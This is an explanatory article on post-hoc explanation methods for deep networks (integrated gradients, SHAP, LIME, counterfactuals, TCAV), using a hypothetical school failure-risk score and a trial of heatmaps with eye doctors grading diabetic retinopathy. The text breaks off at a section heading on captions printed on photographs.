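# Post-hoc explanations of deep networks and their use by parents, students and auditors

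## What post-hoc explanations are and who asks for them

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that software computes after training, without changing the model. A model here is a program that engineers train on many past cases with known outcomes, adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match those outcomes well. The explanation may be a ranked list of inputs, a coloured image, a sentence or a small substitute model. Researchers call the field explainable AI, or XAI. Its best-known method for deep networks, integrated gradients, gives each input a share of the output. Other methods explain the output using human concepts, such as stripes in a photograph, instead of single inputs.

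In a hypothetical case, a school uses a model to estimate each pupil's probability of failing the year from attendance, homework, past marks and other records. The school writes to the family of every pupil whose estimate is above 60 per cent. One girl's estimate is 80 per cent, and her parents write back to ask why.

That "why" can mean at least three things. The girl or her parents may want to know which inputs affected her score, such as her absences in November or last year's mark in maths. They may want to know how her school record would have had to differ for the score to change. Someone responsible for the whole system, such as an auditor working for the school authority, will want to know whether the model depends on something it should not, such as the neighbourhood a pupil lives in. The answer to the auditor's question can be alarming even if the girl's score is about right.

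### From features to a score

The inputs to a model are its features. For the school they are columns in a table (days absent, pieces of late homework, marks), and for a photograph they are the pixels. A deep network is a function that takes the whole list of features, x, and returns a score, f(x). It alternates two simple operations. It multiplies numbers by weights and adds them up, then passes each sum through a fixed non-linear function φ, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero. With three layers the entire network is

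f(x) = W₃ φ(W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

which is the form that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, use for a network of any depth. Training sets the W's and b's. Anyone with access to the network can read them, but there may be millions or billions, and no single one of them means "absences matter".

The gradient of such a function is easy to compute. For each feature, it gives the change in the score per small change in that feature when all the others stay fixed. If one more day's absence would raise the girl's estimate from 80 to about 81 per cent, the gradient for absences is roughly one point per day. That figure applies only to her record. Because the network is non-linear, a missed day may change the score far more, or hardly at all, for a pupil with perfect attendance.

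A local explanation covers one output, while a global explanation covers how the model behaves across many cases. In *Explainable AI in education*, Bellas, Ooge and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference with a teacher who asks why one student received a zero and a policymaker who asks whether a grading platform is biased across groups of students. The family's questions call for local explanations and the auditor's calls for a global one, though an auditor may well start from a single suspicious case.

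Some models need no separate explanation. A decision tree is a series of tests that a person can follow with a finger. A logistic regression gives each feature one fixed weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. Bellas and colleagues call such models inherently interpretable and contrast them with opaque ones such as neural networks, for which developers add an explanation afterwards. They also describe a general trade-off in which the simpler models are less accurate on complex tasks. Whether that holds for one school's attendance records is an empirical matter, and the supplier can settle it by training both kinds and comparing their errors. It is worth settling, because in a readable model the explanation and the computation are the same thing. (Up to a point: a tree with four thousand branches is readable in name only.)

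### Four common methods

A gradient heatmap shows the gradient of the score as colour. Each pixel in a photograph has a red, a green and a blue value, and therefore three gradients. In a basic version, the software colours each pixel according to the largest of the three in absolute size. This drops the sign, so the map shows where the score is sensitive to change but not whether a change would raise or lower it. Computing gradients requires access to the network's internals, which the provider has but an outside auditor may not.

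LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) only requires the ability to run the network. The software makes many copies of the girl's record with changes such as fewer absences or a better mark, and gets the network's score for each. It then fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum, to those scores, with the copies closest to her real record counting most. The weights of the simple model are the explanation. Because they describe the simple model and not the network itself, how useful they are depends on how closely the two match for records like hers. It also depends on how the software generated the copies, some of which may describe pupils who could not exist.

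SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among players who achieve more together than apart. Suppose the girl differs from a typical pupil in only two features, absences and late homework. The model gives the typical pupil 20 per cent, a pupil with only her absences 50, a pupil with only her late homework 30, and the girl, who has both, 80. If absences are added first, they contribute 30 points and homework contributes another 30. If homework is added first, it contributes 10 and absences contribute 50. SHAP averages each feature's contribution over the two orders, which gives absences 40 points and homework 20. With twenty features there are more than two quintillion orders, so the software samples them or takes shortcuts. The results also depend on how someone chooses to define a "typical" pupil.

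A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input, usually the smallest the software can find, that would have changed the output. It does not assign shares to the inputs. On the same figures, the girl's score would have been 30 with typical attendance or 50 with punctual homework. Both are below the school's threshold of 60, so either change could serve as the explanation. These are statements about her score, not about whether she would pass the year. Bellas and colleagues give a looser example, in which a drop-out model indicates that lower lecture attendance means a higher risk. A student could not learn from it how many lectures would have been enough.

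Heatmaps, LIME and SHAP all assign importance to features, but there are no known correct values to check them against. Wang and colleagues explain that an input with d features has d unknown importance values and only one prediction to constrain them, so infinitely many answers fit. In the SHAP example, 40 and 20 add up to the 60 points that separate the girl from the typical pupil, but so do 30 and 30. Researchers can delete a feature and measure the change in the score, but deletion also introduces noise, which may cause the score to drop. They therefore specify properties that an attribution, the number a method gives to a feature, should have. One is completeness, which requires the attributions to add up to the model's output for the input minus its output for a baseline, the reference input (here the typical pupil). Another is that a feature the model ignores must get zero. Wang and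 colleagues caution that such conditions alone may not be enough to make an explanation meaningful or useful.

Because there is no answer key, faithfulness has to be kept separate from plausibility. Faithfulness, which some authors call correctness or fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. If the girl had glandular fever in November and the explanation points to absences, her parents will find it convincing, but that is evidence only of plausibility. Most of her 80 per cent might come from the school she attended before, and an explanation that missed this would have convinced them just as well. A faithful explanation can also look implausible. Wang and colleagues recall an image model that separated wolves from husky dogs by the snow in the background. A heatmap with all its colour on the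 snow would look broken to most viewers, but an auditor would need it because it shows what the model relies on.

### What each group wants to know

People who build models developed these methods. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), using credit scoring as its example, describes the methods as aimed mainly at technical staff and argues that technical detail alone does not give a credit applicant knowledge to act on. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) matches explanation formats to their recipients: numbers and interactive tools for developers, mixed forms of documentation for people who validate a system, quick visuals for operators such as clinicians, and plain language or counterfactuals for people affected by a decision.

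The closest thing schools have to an official account is the report by Bellas and colleagues, written for the European Digital Education Hub, an online community for people in education started by the European Commission and run by a consortium of 13 organisations. The report gives its authors' views, not the Commission's, and is expert opinion gathered fairly quickly. According to CIEDix (2025), an educational innovation centre whose adviser José Viñas took part, the working group of 34 professionals held 13 online meetings and a workshop in Brussels between September and December 2024. The authors say they invented the scenarios in the legal chapter because there were too few tested and publicly documented ones.

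Their chapter on stakeholders is clearest about students. A student who uses a tutoring system should be able to find out, in language suited to the student's age, why it assigned a certain exercise, how it assesses performance, what methods it uses to hold attention, and whether a person can step in. The chapter also covers the teacher, the curriculum designer, the educational leader, the policymaker and the developer. Parents have no heading of their own, but they appear as recipients of reports and dashboards, and in one example as the audience for "a quick explanation" of how the system noticed that Emma, an invented ten-year-old, had trouble with fractions. That explanation might satisfy parents who are following a child's progress, but it would be of little use to parents who want to dispute a prediction. The authors do imagine such parents elsewhere, in a scenario about opaque essay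 grades, and mention the legal right to an explanation.

There is even less on auditors. Bellas and colleagues want systems to keep logs that an internal or external audit can check, and they suggest that feature-based explanations help to locate sources of bias. Their most concrete example of a bias check is an alert that female students receive 30 per cent fewer advanced tasks than male peers with equivalent performance. Counting tasks by sex and performance would produce that figure without an attribution method. Attributions would become useful afterwards, in searching for the features behind the gap.

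In *Information that matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2025) let lay people ask the questions themselves. They interviewed 24 people, nearly all with no more than everyday experience of AI. Twelve considered a score that Austria's public employment agency had planned to use to predict job-seekers' chances, and twelve considered a wristband that detects falls and monitors older people in care. The employment score, which never went live, was a logistic regression and therefore a readable model. Each participant had two 15-minute periods to question the examiner, who answered aloud from prepared material. For the second period, participants also had a list of typical questions that other researchers had collected from AI practitioners. All but one participant then voted on whether to adopt the system.

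The largest group of questions, 187, concerned the system's specifications, such as its features, functions and errors. Another 89 concerned its use in practice, 69 its context and 43 its data. The first figure overstates how much participants wanted technical detail, because many of those questions came up only once they had the list in hand. However, most of the 31 questions about features came before the list, and 28 of the 31 concerned the employment score. People who consider a score about a person do ask, unprompted, which inputs count. One personnel counsellor asked what "regional labour market" meant, learned that it also stood in for place of residence, and called it "quite discriminatory". The counsellor had no technical training, but learning what the feature meant was enough to raise the same question an auditor would ask.

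The resulting catalogue has no category for what would have changed the result. This may well be because participants were voting on a system and had no score of their own to improve. They did ask 18 questions about the intention behind the system, which heatmaps and SHAP values do not show. Schmude and colleagues found that this interest was associated with a perception of high risk.

Attributions also do not answer the 51 questions about errors, limitations and reliability. A parent who asks how often the school's warnings reach families whose children would have passed needs an error rate, and error rates are easy to misinterpret. Bellas and colleagues describe an invented case of a student whom a detector wrongly accuses of handing in AI-written work. They take 99 per cent recall to mean that one student in a hundred may face a false accusation, but recall is the share of AI-written texts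 that the detector catches. The risk to honest students depends on the false-positive rate, which recall does not measure.

After receiving answers, four participants rated their own understanding higher and six rated it lower, while nine became more confident in their decision. A lower rating may be a sign of progress. One job-seeker said, "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it". Confidence that rises without understanding is more worrying, particularly when the provider, the organisation that runs the model and issues the explanation, wants people to agree. The sample was small, came from one region and included no group recruited as parents or pupils, so the counts cannot be used to estimate proportions in schools. Some participants wanted someone else to make the judgement and asked what the examiner would have decided. Schmude and colleagues treat this as a normal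 way of dividing mental work that carries a risk of over-dependence. They propose that researchers work with the civil society organisations that already advise people on money, education and legal aid.

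## Integrated gradients and a trial with eye doctors

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), who worked at Google, derived integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* from a short list of axioms, or properties they thought any attribution should have. They had first looked for a way to judge attribution methods by experiment but found none they trusted. If a heatmap of a butterfly photograph has colour on the leaf below the butterfly, the method may be at fault, or the network may really use leaves to recognise butterflies, and they could not think of a test to distinguish the two cases.

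### Why a plain gradient fails

In a linear model, a feature's weight times its value is its contribution to the score. The gradient plays the part of the weight in a deep network, so gradient times value is a natural first attempt at an attribution. It breaks down where the score levels off, as Sundararajan and colleagues show with a network of a single input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Suppose a network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Its output equals x below x = 1 and stays at 1 from there on. Between a baseline of x = 0 and an input of x = 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and x must account for the whole change because it is the only input. But the curve is flat at x = 2, so the gradient there is zero, and so is an attribution based on it.

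The same thing could happen at the school. Suppose the estimated risk of failing rises with every missed day up to 20 and then levels off. If a pupil missed 40 days, her explanation would give absences no importance, because one day more or less would not change her score.

Integrated gradients solves this by averaging the gradients along the path from the baseline to the input. Between x = 0 and x = 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is one half. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives x an attribution of 1, which is the full change in the output.

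### The formula

With many features, the software moves all of them together along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. The number α is the fraction of the way covered so far. For a network F, the attribution of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

or, in words, the distance the feature travels multiplied by its average gradient along the line.

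Completeness, the property that the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), follows from calculus. When α grows by a tiny amount dα, feature i moves by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)dα, which changes the score by that distance times the feature's gradient. By the chain rule, these changes add up across features to the total change in the score over that step. Adding the steps from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the score at the end of the line minus the score at the start.

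A computer cannot take infinitely many steps, so it takes m of them and evaluates the gradient at the end of each:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5 per cent of the integral, although they used up to 1,000 for a translation network. They advise developers to check that the attributions add up to roughly the right total and to use more steps if they do not.

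Integrated gradients needs a score that changes gradually. A decision tree's output stays constant and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and the method would return only zeros. For a model that adds up weighted features, the formula reduces to each feature's weight times its distance from the baseline, which anyone can work out by hand. A school or public agency that uses one of these simpler models has no reason to use the method.

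### The other axioms

Sensitivity has two parts. First, if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and their scores differ, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient failed this requirement. Second, a feature that has no effect on the function must get zero attribution.

Implementation invariance concerns networks that compute the same function in different ways. Two training runs can end with different weights and still produce the same output for every possible input, and the attributions should then be the same as well. Sundararajan and colleagues give a pair of this kind:

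ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. Two older methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, give different attributions for the two networks. They pass the score back layer by layer, and they avoid the problem of flat regions by using the whole difference between input and baseline instead of a gradient. The chain rule, which makes a gradient independent of the steps between input and output, does not hold for such differences.

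Linearity means that if the school's estimate is a weighted average of two networks' outputs, its attributions must be the same weighted average of the two networks' attributions. Symmetry means that two features must receive equal attributions if swapping their values never changes the function's output and the features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline.

### One student and three baselines

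Suppose a school's risk score is F = a·m, where a is absences and m is missed assignments, both scaled from 0 to 1. A student with a = 0.8 and m = 0.5 has a score of 0.40. The gradient is m for absences and a for missed assignments.

The first baseline is a perfect record, (0, 0). Along the line from there to the student, m rises evenly from 0 to 0.5 and averages 0.25, so absences get 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20. Similarly, a averages 0.4, so missed assignments get 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. Two other baselines give different results.

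| Baseline (a, m) | Score at baseline | Absences | Missed assignments | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| (0.4, 0) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| (0.4, 0.3) | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.28 |

The student and the model are the same in every row, but the pupil she is compared with changes. The two features tie when that pupil has a perfect record (top row). Missed assignments lead by three to one when the pupil is often away but hands everything in (middle row), and absences lead when the pupil has moderate amounts of both problems (bottom row). All three rows are correct, so a letter telling her parents that the score is "mainly due to missed assignments" is incomplete unless it also states who she is compared with.

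The number of steps also affects the result. With the baseline at (0, 0) and four steps, the software computes the gradient for absences at 0.125, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.5. These average 0.3125 instead of 0.25, because each value comes from the end of its step and the gradient is rising. Both features then get 0.25, for a total of 0.50 instead of the true 0.40. With twenty steps, the total is 0.42. Comparing the total with the difference between the two scores reveals the error and takes two more runs of the network. But this check only catches arithmetic errors, so all three baselines in the table pass it.

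### Choosing the baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black picture as the baseline for images, and for text an input in which the numbers representing each word are all zero. They want the baseline to have a score near zero, so that the attributions can be read as shares of the score, and to contain no signal of its own. A low score alone is not enough, because someone could alter a photograph of a microscope imperceptibly so that the network gives it a score of zero for "elephant", and attributions measured from that picture could reflect the alteration.

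With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives every black pixel in a photograph an attribution of zero, because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the difference between the pixel's value and the baseline's. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) points out that this is a problem when a network has to identify a blackbird, since the pixels that make up the bird may matter a great deal to the network.

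Something similar would happen if a school used its average pupil as the baseline. A girl with exactly the average number of absences would get an attribution of zero for absences, even if the average was high and added twenty points to everyone's risk. A table of pupils also has no obvious equivalent of the black picture, because zero absences is a good record rather than a lack of information.

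Researchers have tried many substitutes, including white images, blurred copies of the photograph, random noise, and averages over many baselines drawn from the training data. Averaging preserves a modified form of completeness, in which the attributions add up to the score minus the average score of the baselines. For the student above, averaging the three rows gives attributions of about 0.15 for absences and 0.21 for missed assignments. These averages are a reasonable summary, but they still depend on the choice of baselines.

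Zhuo and Ge (2024) report in *IG²* that there is no consensus on the best baseline. In one example, a photograph of a Doberman, the heatmap made with a black baseline misses the dark parts of the dog and highlights the white background. Their method changes the photograph step by step until the network's internal activations resemble those for a picture of something else. It uses the end point as the baseline and the route there in place of the straight line. The comparison therefore depends on both the picture and the network, and the heatmaps in their experiments were cleaner. However, the baseline is harder to describe. A parent can follow "compared with an average pupil", but would need a further explanation of a baseline that an optimisation procedure found for one particular child.

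### Is it the only method with these properties?

Sundararajan and colleagues went beyond claiming that their method satisfies the axioms and also argued for its use of the straight line from baseline to input. Many other paths are possible, and each yields its own attributions. They cited a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman to argue that only such "path methods" satisfy implementation invariance, linearity, completeness and the rule that irrelevant features get zero. They then offered a proof that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. Both parts of the argument have since needed repair.

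Friedman's theorem is about sharing a project's cost among its users, where the cost never falls when somebody asks for more and nobody's share is negative. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the theorem does not carry over to deep networks, because a network's score can rise or fall as a feature increases and its attributions can be negative. For example, one route to the student at (0.8, 0.5) starts at (0, 0), raises absences to 1, raises missed assignments to 0.5, then lowers absences to 0.8. It attributes 0.50 to missed assignments and −0.10 to absences. These add up to the correct 0.40 and the route satisfies all four axioms, but absences have a negative share in a model where more absences never lower the risk.

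To exclude such results, Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative attributions when the score never falls as features move from the baseline towards the input. A version of the claim then holds. The remaining methods use paths on which no feature moves back towards the baseline, or average over such paths. Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, are one such average, because each order of adding the features is a path of this kind.

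Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas found a different flaw in the symmetry argument in 2021. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) explain in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that the axiom only constrains cases where the two features have equal values. A method could use the straight line for students whose absences and missed assignments are equal and, for everyone else, raise absences first, then missed assignments. It would preserve symmetry and give the student at (0.8, 0.5) nothing for absences and 0.40 for missed assignments.

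Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close this gap by also requiring that attributions do not depend on units, so that a temperature gets the same share whether the data record it in Fahrenheit or Celsius. They prove that integrated gradients is then the only method left among those that use a single path that never doubles back. They also give three other sets of axioms that single it out among attribution methods more broadly. They still think it "unlikely that there is a single best attribution method", and expect that other properties, suited to other uses, would favour a different one. All of these theorems take the baseline as given, so a school cannot use them to choose which row of the table to send home.

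Sundararajan and colleagues themselves give an example in which integrated gradients and Shapley values disagree and neither is plainly wrong. The function is min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Similarly, a workshop with one bicycle frame and three pairs of wheels can build one bicycle. Integrated gradients follows the straight line from the baseline to the input, along which frames are always in shorter supply, so it assigns all the credit to the frame and none to the wheels. Shapley values average over the two orders in which the parts can be added. Whichever part is added second completes the bicycle, so each gets half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective".

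Attributions can also change abruptly in the workshop example. With 100 frames and 101 pairs of wheels, integrated gradients attributes all 100 bicycles to the frames, but with 101 frames and 100 pairs of wheels, it attributes them all to the wheels. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that networks that use ReLU or a function that picks the largest of several numbers can behave this way, so two pupils with almost identical records and scores might receive very different explanations.

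Shapley values and integrated gradients also treat powers differently. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider a function that raises one feature's distance from its baseline to the 100th power and multiplies the result by another feature's distance. Shapley values split the credit evenly, while integrated gradients gives 100/101 of it to the first feature. They find the uneven split more equitable, which is an argument for integrated gradients if one shares that intuition. Integrated gradients also requires less computation. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, with each pixel counted as one feature, Shapley values require 10,000 runs of the network for even a single order of adding the pixels, while integrated gradients requires a few hundred gradients along a straight line.

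### What the numbers leave out

Sundararajan and colleagues end by acknowledging that they have not addressed interactions between features or the logic that the network employs. The student's score makes the omission concrete. Besides a·m, consider a second model, 0.25a + 0.4m. It also gives her 0.40, and from a baseline of (0, 0) it also gives 0.20 to each feature. Under the second model, perfect attendance would have halved her score. Under a·m it would have reduced the score to zero, because absences there matter only in combination with missed assignments. The two explanations are identical, so her parents could not learn from them which of these models the school uses. (A later theorem establishes how far this limit extends.)

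An incomplete account can still be useful to developers. Sundararajan and colleagues applied their method to a chemistry network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target. They noticed that several atoms in one molecule had identical attributions despite being bonded to different neighbours, which led them to a design fault that kept the network from taking neighbours properly into account. In a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, they found that the word "charles" counted towards classifying a question as yes-or-no, an undesirable correlation. Both discoveries depended on someone who knew what a sensible attribution would look like and could inspect the network.

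The accuracy of attributions remains hard to measure. Some researchers scramble a network's weights and check whether the heatmap changes, which can expose a bad method but does not measure how accurate a good one is. In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) tested accuracy more directly by generating artificial tables from known rules, so that the importance of every column was known in advance. Each table had 20 columns, but only five or six affected the outcome and the rest were noise. Katakam trained a network on each table and compared each method's ranking of the columns with the true ranking, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. Integrated gradients scored 0.56 on a table with a linear rule, 0.40 on one with a non-linear rule and 0.43 on one where columns acted in combination. SHAP scored 0.64, 0.51 and 0.47. Katakam's new method scored highest on all three. Integrated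 gradients also assigned 25 to 53 per cent of its total attribution to the noise columns.

These figures probably make the methods look worse than they are. Katakam's reference values come from the rule that generated the data, while the methods explain the trained network, which can depart from that rule. Katakam reports that the network fitted its training data perfectly even though some of the outcomes were random. It must have memorised some of that randomness, quite possibly through the noise columns, in which case attributing part of the score to them is faithful. The reference values for the two harder tables are also gradients at a single point multiplied by distance from the average. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a line, so it would not have matched these values exactly even if the network had learned the rule perfectly.

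Katakam also used two real tables, one on adult incomes and one on credit-card default. For each method, the software replaced the columns ranked most important overall with their averages, retrained the network and measured how much accuracy it lost. The losses for the five methods were within a hundredth of each other. The choice of method therefore seems to make little difference when finding out which features matter across a whole population, but the artificial tables suggest it may matter much more when explaining one pupil's score.

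### The trial with eye doctors

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness. Doctors screen for it by examining photographs of the back of the eye. By 2016 Google had a deep network that graded such photographs, and Sundararajan and colleagues used it as one of their examples. Their heatmap of one retina highlighted a few spots that coincided with visible lesions, with positive values around the edges of the lesions and negative values inside them. They suggested that specialists might use such maps to build trust in the network and to decide borderline cases.

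Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*. Ten ophthalmologists (five general ophthalmologists, four retina specialists and one retina specialist in training) graded 1,796 photographs from 1,612 diabetic patients on the usual five-step scale, from no disease to the most severe form. In one condition they saw only the photograph. In another they also saw a bar chart of the network's scores for the five grades, and in the third they saw the photograph, the bar chart and a heatmap made with integrated gradients. The researchers compared every reading with a reference grade that retina specialists had agreed on through discussion.

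The main results are for moderate or worse disease. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the doctors identified, and specificity is the share of the others whom they cleared. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Condition | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 79.4% (72.3–86.5) | 96.6% (95.9–97.4) |
| With grades | 87.5% (85.1–89.9) | 96.1% (95.5–96.7) |
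| With grades and heatmap | 88.7% (84.9–92.5) | 95.5% (94.8–96.1) |

Nearly all of the improvement came with the grades. At these rates, in a clinic with 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have moderate or worse disease, doctors with only the photograph would find 79 of the 100 and wrongly flag 31 of the other 900. With the grades, they would find about 88 and wrongly flag 35. Adding the heatmap would bring those numbers to 89 and 41, which is roughly one more patient found and five or six more false alarms. The intervals overlap, and both differences could be due to chance.

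The clearest evidence that heatmaps could mislead comes from how often doctors' grades exactly matched the reference grade. Doctors who saw grades and heatmaps were more accurate than unassisted doctors for patients with the disease, but less accurate for patients without it (p = 0.006). One possible explanation is that a heatmap always has a brightest spot. On a healthy retina that spot marks nothing important, but a doctor who searches there for a lesion may convince herself that she sees one. The trial did not test meaningless heatmaps or heatmaps from another method, so it cannot show whether the doctors responded to what integrated gradients had computed or simply to coloured dots.

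Heatmaps did seem to help in some difficult cases where it is useful to know where to look. An abstract with the same title on Google Research's website (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) covers nine readers and 1,804 images and appears to describe an earlier version of the analysis. There too, the maps gave no benefit beyond the grades in most cases. But they did help further when there was some disease and the network was unsure, when the photograph was poor, and when an eye with the most severe form had signs that doctors often missed, such as scars from earlier laser treatment.

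The effect of assistance also depended on the doctors' expertise. According to Medical Xpress (2019), general ophthalmologists were significantly less accurate than the network when working alone but matched it with assistance. Retina specialists were about as accurate as the network on their own and outperformed it with assistance. This suggests that the specialists could tell when to overrule the network, while the general ophthalmologists improved mostly by following it.

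Both kinds of assistance made all the doctors more confident, and slower. Nale (2018) reported that grading took 10 to 30 seconds longer per image, based on results from nine readers that Sayres presented at a conference in 2018. In the published trial, the doctors sped up with practice, most of all in the heatmap condition. The rise in confidence is not entirely welcome, because it occurred across a group of patients that included some for whom heatmaps made the grading worse.

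*Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* (Sayres and Krause, 2018), Google's announcement of the trial, illustrates the benefits of assistance with two photographs. For both, it compares doctors without assistance to doctors who saw grades only. In one, two of three unassisted doctors found no disease in an eye with moderate retinopathy. The network also scored "no disease" highest but gave some weight to "moderate", and all three doctors who saw its scores gave the right answer. The bar chart of scores apparently helped them by showing the network's uncertainty, which a heatmap of one score does not show.

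A doctor can check whether there is a lesion at a highlighted spot. The parents of the student with a score of 0.40 can confirm that she was absent, but they cannot check whether her absences contributed as much to her score as the figure of 0.20 implies. If trained readers who could check the heatmap against the eye still did worse on healthy patients, there is little reason to assume that parents, who can check less, would do better.

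The trial is now seven years old, and both the networks and the heatmaps in use have changed since. In a randomised trial in Mexico, *Screening Diabetic Retinopathy Using an Automated Retinal Image Analysis System*, 17 ophthalmologists training as retina specialists each evaluated 45 images from a pool of 100 patients, half of whom needed a referral. The researchers gave them heatmaps made with layer-wise relevance propagation, even though that method fails implementation invariance, one of the axioms in the mathematical case for integrated gradients. Biswas, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks in Diabetic Retinopathy Grading*, returned to integrated gradients and also used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights broader regions of an image. They asked whether networks grade retinas by the same criteria as human professionals, which they say nobody had yet investigated.

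## Concept-based explanations and a test with lay viewers

An attribution is only as easy to understand as the input it belongs to. Parents know what "days absent" means, but a photograph of 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000 colour values as inputs, none of which has a name. A viewer who sees a heatmap over part of an animal has to decide whether the network responded to the ear, the fur or the outline. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, imagine two photographs of cats whose heatmaps differ in how brightly they mark the ears. A viewer could not tell from these how much ears matter for the class "cat". Heatmaps are local explanations, so anyone who wants a general conclusion has to look through many of them and judge by eye.

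In concept-based methods, a person picks a concept that already has a name, such as stripes, and software measures whether it affects the network's output. The best-known of these methods is testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Kim and colleagues introduced. The user defines a concept by collecting examples of it, so the concept does not have to be an input to the network or a label in its training data.

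This is less necessary for tables. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, point out that table columns often contain attributes, such as sex, that can serve as concepts directly. But a table may still lack a column for the reason a family would give. The school's records might list absences by week but have no column called "long illness".

### From a set of examples to a score

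To find out whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", the user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. The sets can be small. In one test, Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from an image search and found that arms mattered for the class "dumbbell".

The software runs all the pictures through the network up to one chosen layer and records the activations, the numbers that the layer passes on. Each picture becomes a point in a space with one dimension per activation. A linear classifier then finds a flat boundary that separates the striped pictures from the random ones as well as possible. The concept vector is the arrow at right angles to that boundary, pointing to the striped side.

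If the boundary also separates new pictures well, the layer encodes the concept. That does not yet mean that the network uses it, as Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, emphasise. To test for use, the software takes each photograph of a zebra and calculates how the zebra score would change if the activations moved a tiny distance along the concept vector. This is a directional derivative. For a photograph x with activations a(x), a concept vector v and a function h that stands for the rest of the network, it is

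S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h is like the earlier one, but is taken with respect to the activations rather than the pixels. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive. A TCAV score near 1 means that a move towards stripes almost always raises the zebra score. A TCAV score near 0 means that it almost never does, and one near 0.5 means that it has no consistent effect.

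Any two sets of pictures produce some vector, even if both sets are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with fresh random pictures, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if a t-test shows that its scores differ from 0.5. This check removed at least one misleading result, in which the concept "dotted" scored high for zebras in one layer.

### Five pupils and one concept

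Suppose the school's network has a layer with only two activations, u and v, and the school nurse wants to know whether long illness raises the risk score. She picks the records of two pupils who were ill for months, and their activations are (5, 8) and (8, 4). Two random pupils have (1, 5) and (4, 1). The boundary that separates the two pairs with the widest gap on either side is the line 4u + 3v = 31.5. The concept vector for "long illness" is the arrow of length 1 at right angles to this line, (0.8, 0.6).

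The rest of the network computes h = 2 + (u² − v²)/20, and a final step turns h into a probability. The gradient of h is (u/10, −v/10). The table applies this gradient to five pupils who failed the year.

| Pupil | Activations | Gradient | S(x) | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 2) | (0.5, −0.2) | 0.28 | yes |
| B | (6, 3) | (0.6, −0.3) | 0.30 | yes |
| C | (4, 4) | (0.4, −0.4) | 0.08 | yes |
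| D | (3, 4) | (0.3, −0.4) | 0 | no |
| E | (2, 5) | (0.2, −0.5) | −0.14 | no |

Three of the five values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.6. Pupil C counts as much as pupil B, although the effect on B is almost four times as large. Pupil D's value is exactly zero. If the nurse had drawn two other random pupils and the vector had turned one degree towards the u axis, D's value would have been positive and the score would have been 0.8.

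### Concepts in working networks

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two widely used image networks. Some results were predictable, such as the importance of red for fire engines. An auditor would be interested to see that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and that one racial group was relevant to "ping-pong ball", although nobody had trained the networks to recognise sex or race.

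They also tested a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, the eye disease in the trial with heatmaps. For the most severe grade, the concepts doctors use had high scores. For mild disease, a type of lesion that indicates a higher grade also scored fairly high, and the network often graded mild cases as moderate. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that lesion less weight for mild disease. A heatmap of one retina could mark such a lesion, but it would not link the lesion to a mistake the network makes across a whole grade. This was one expert's reaction, not a trial of whether concept scores improve grading.

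### Captions printed on photographs

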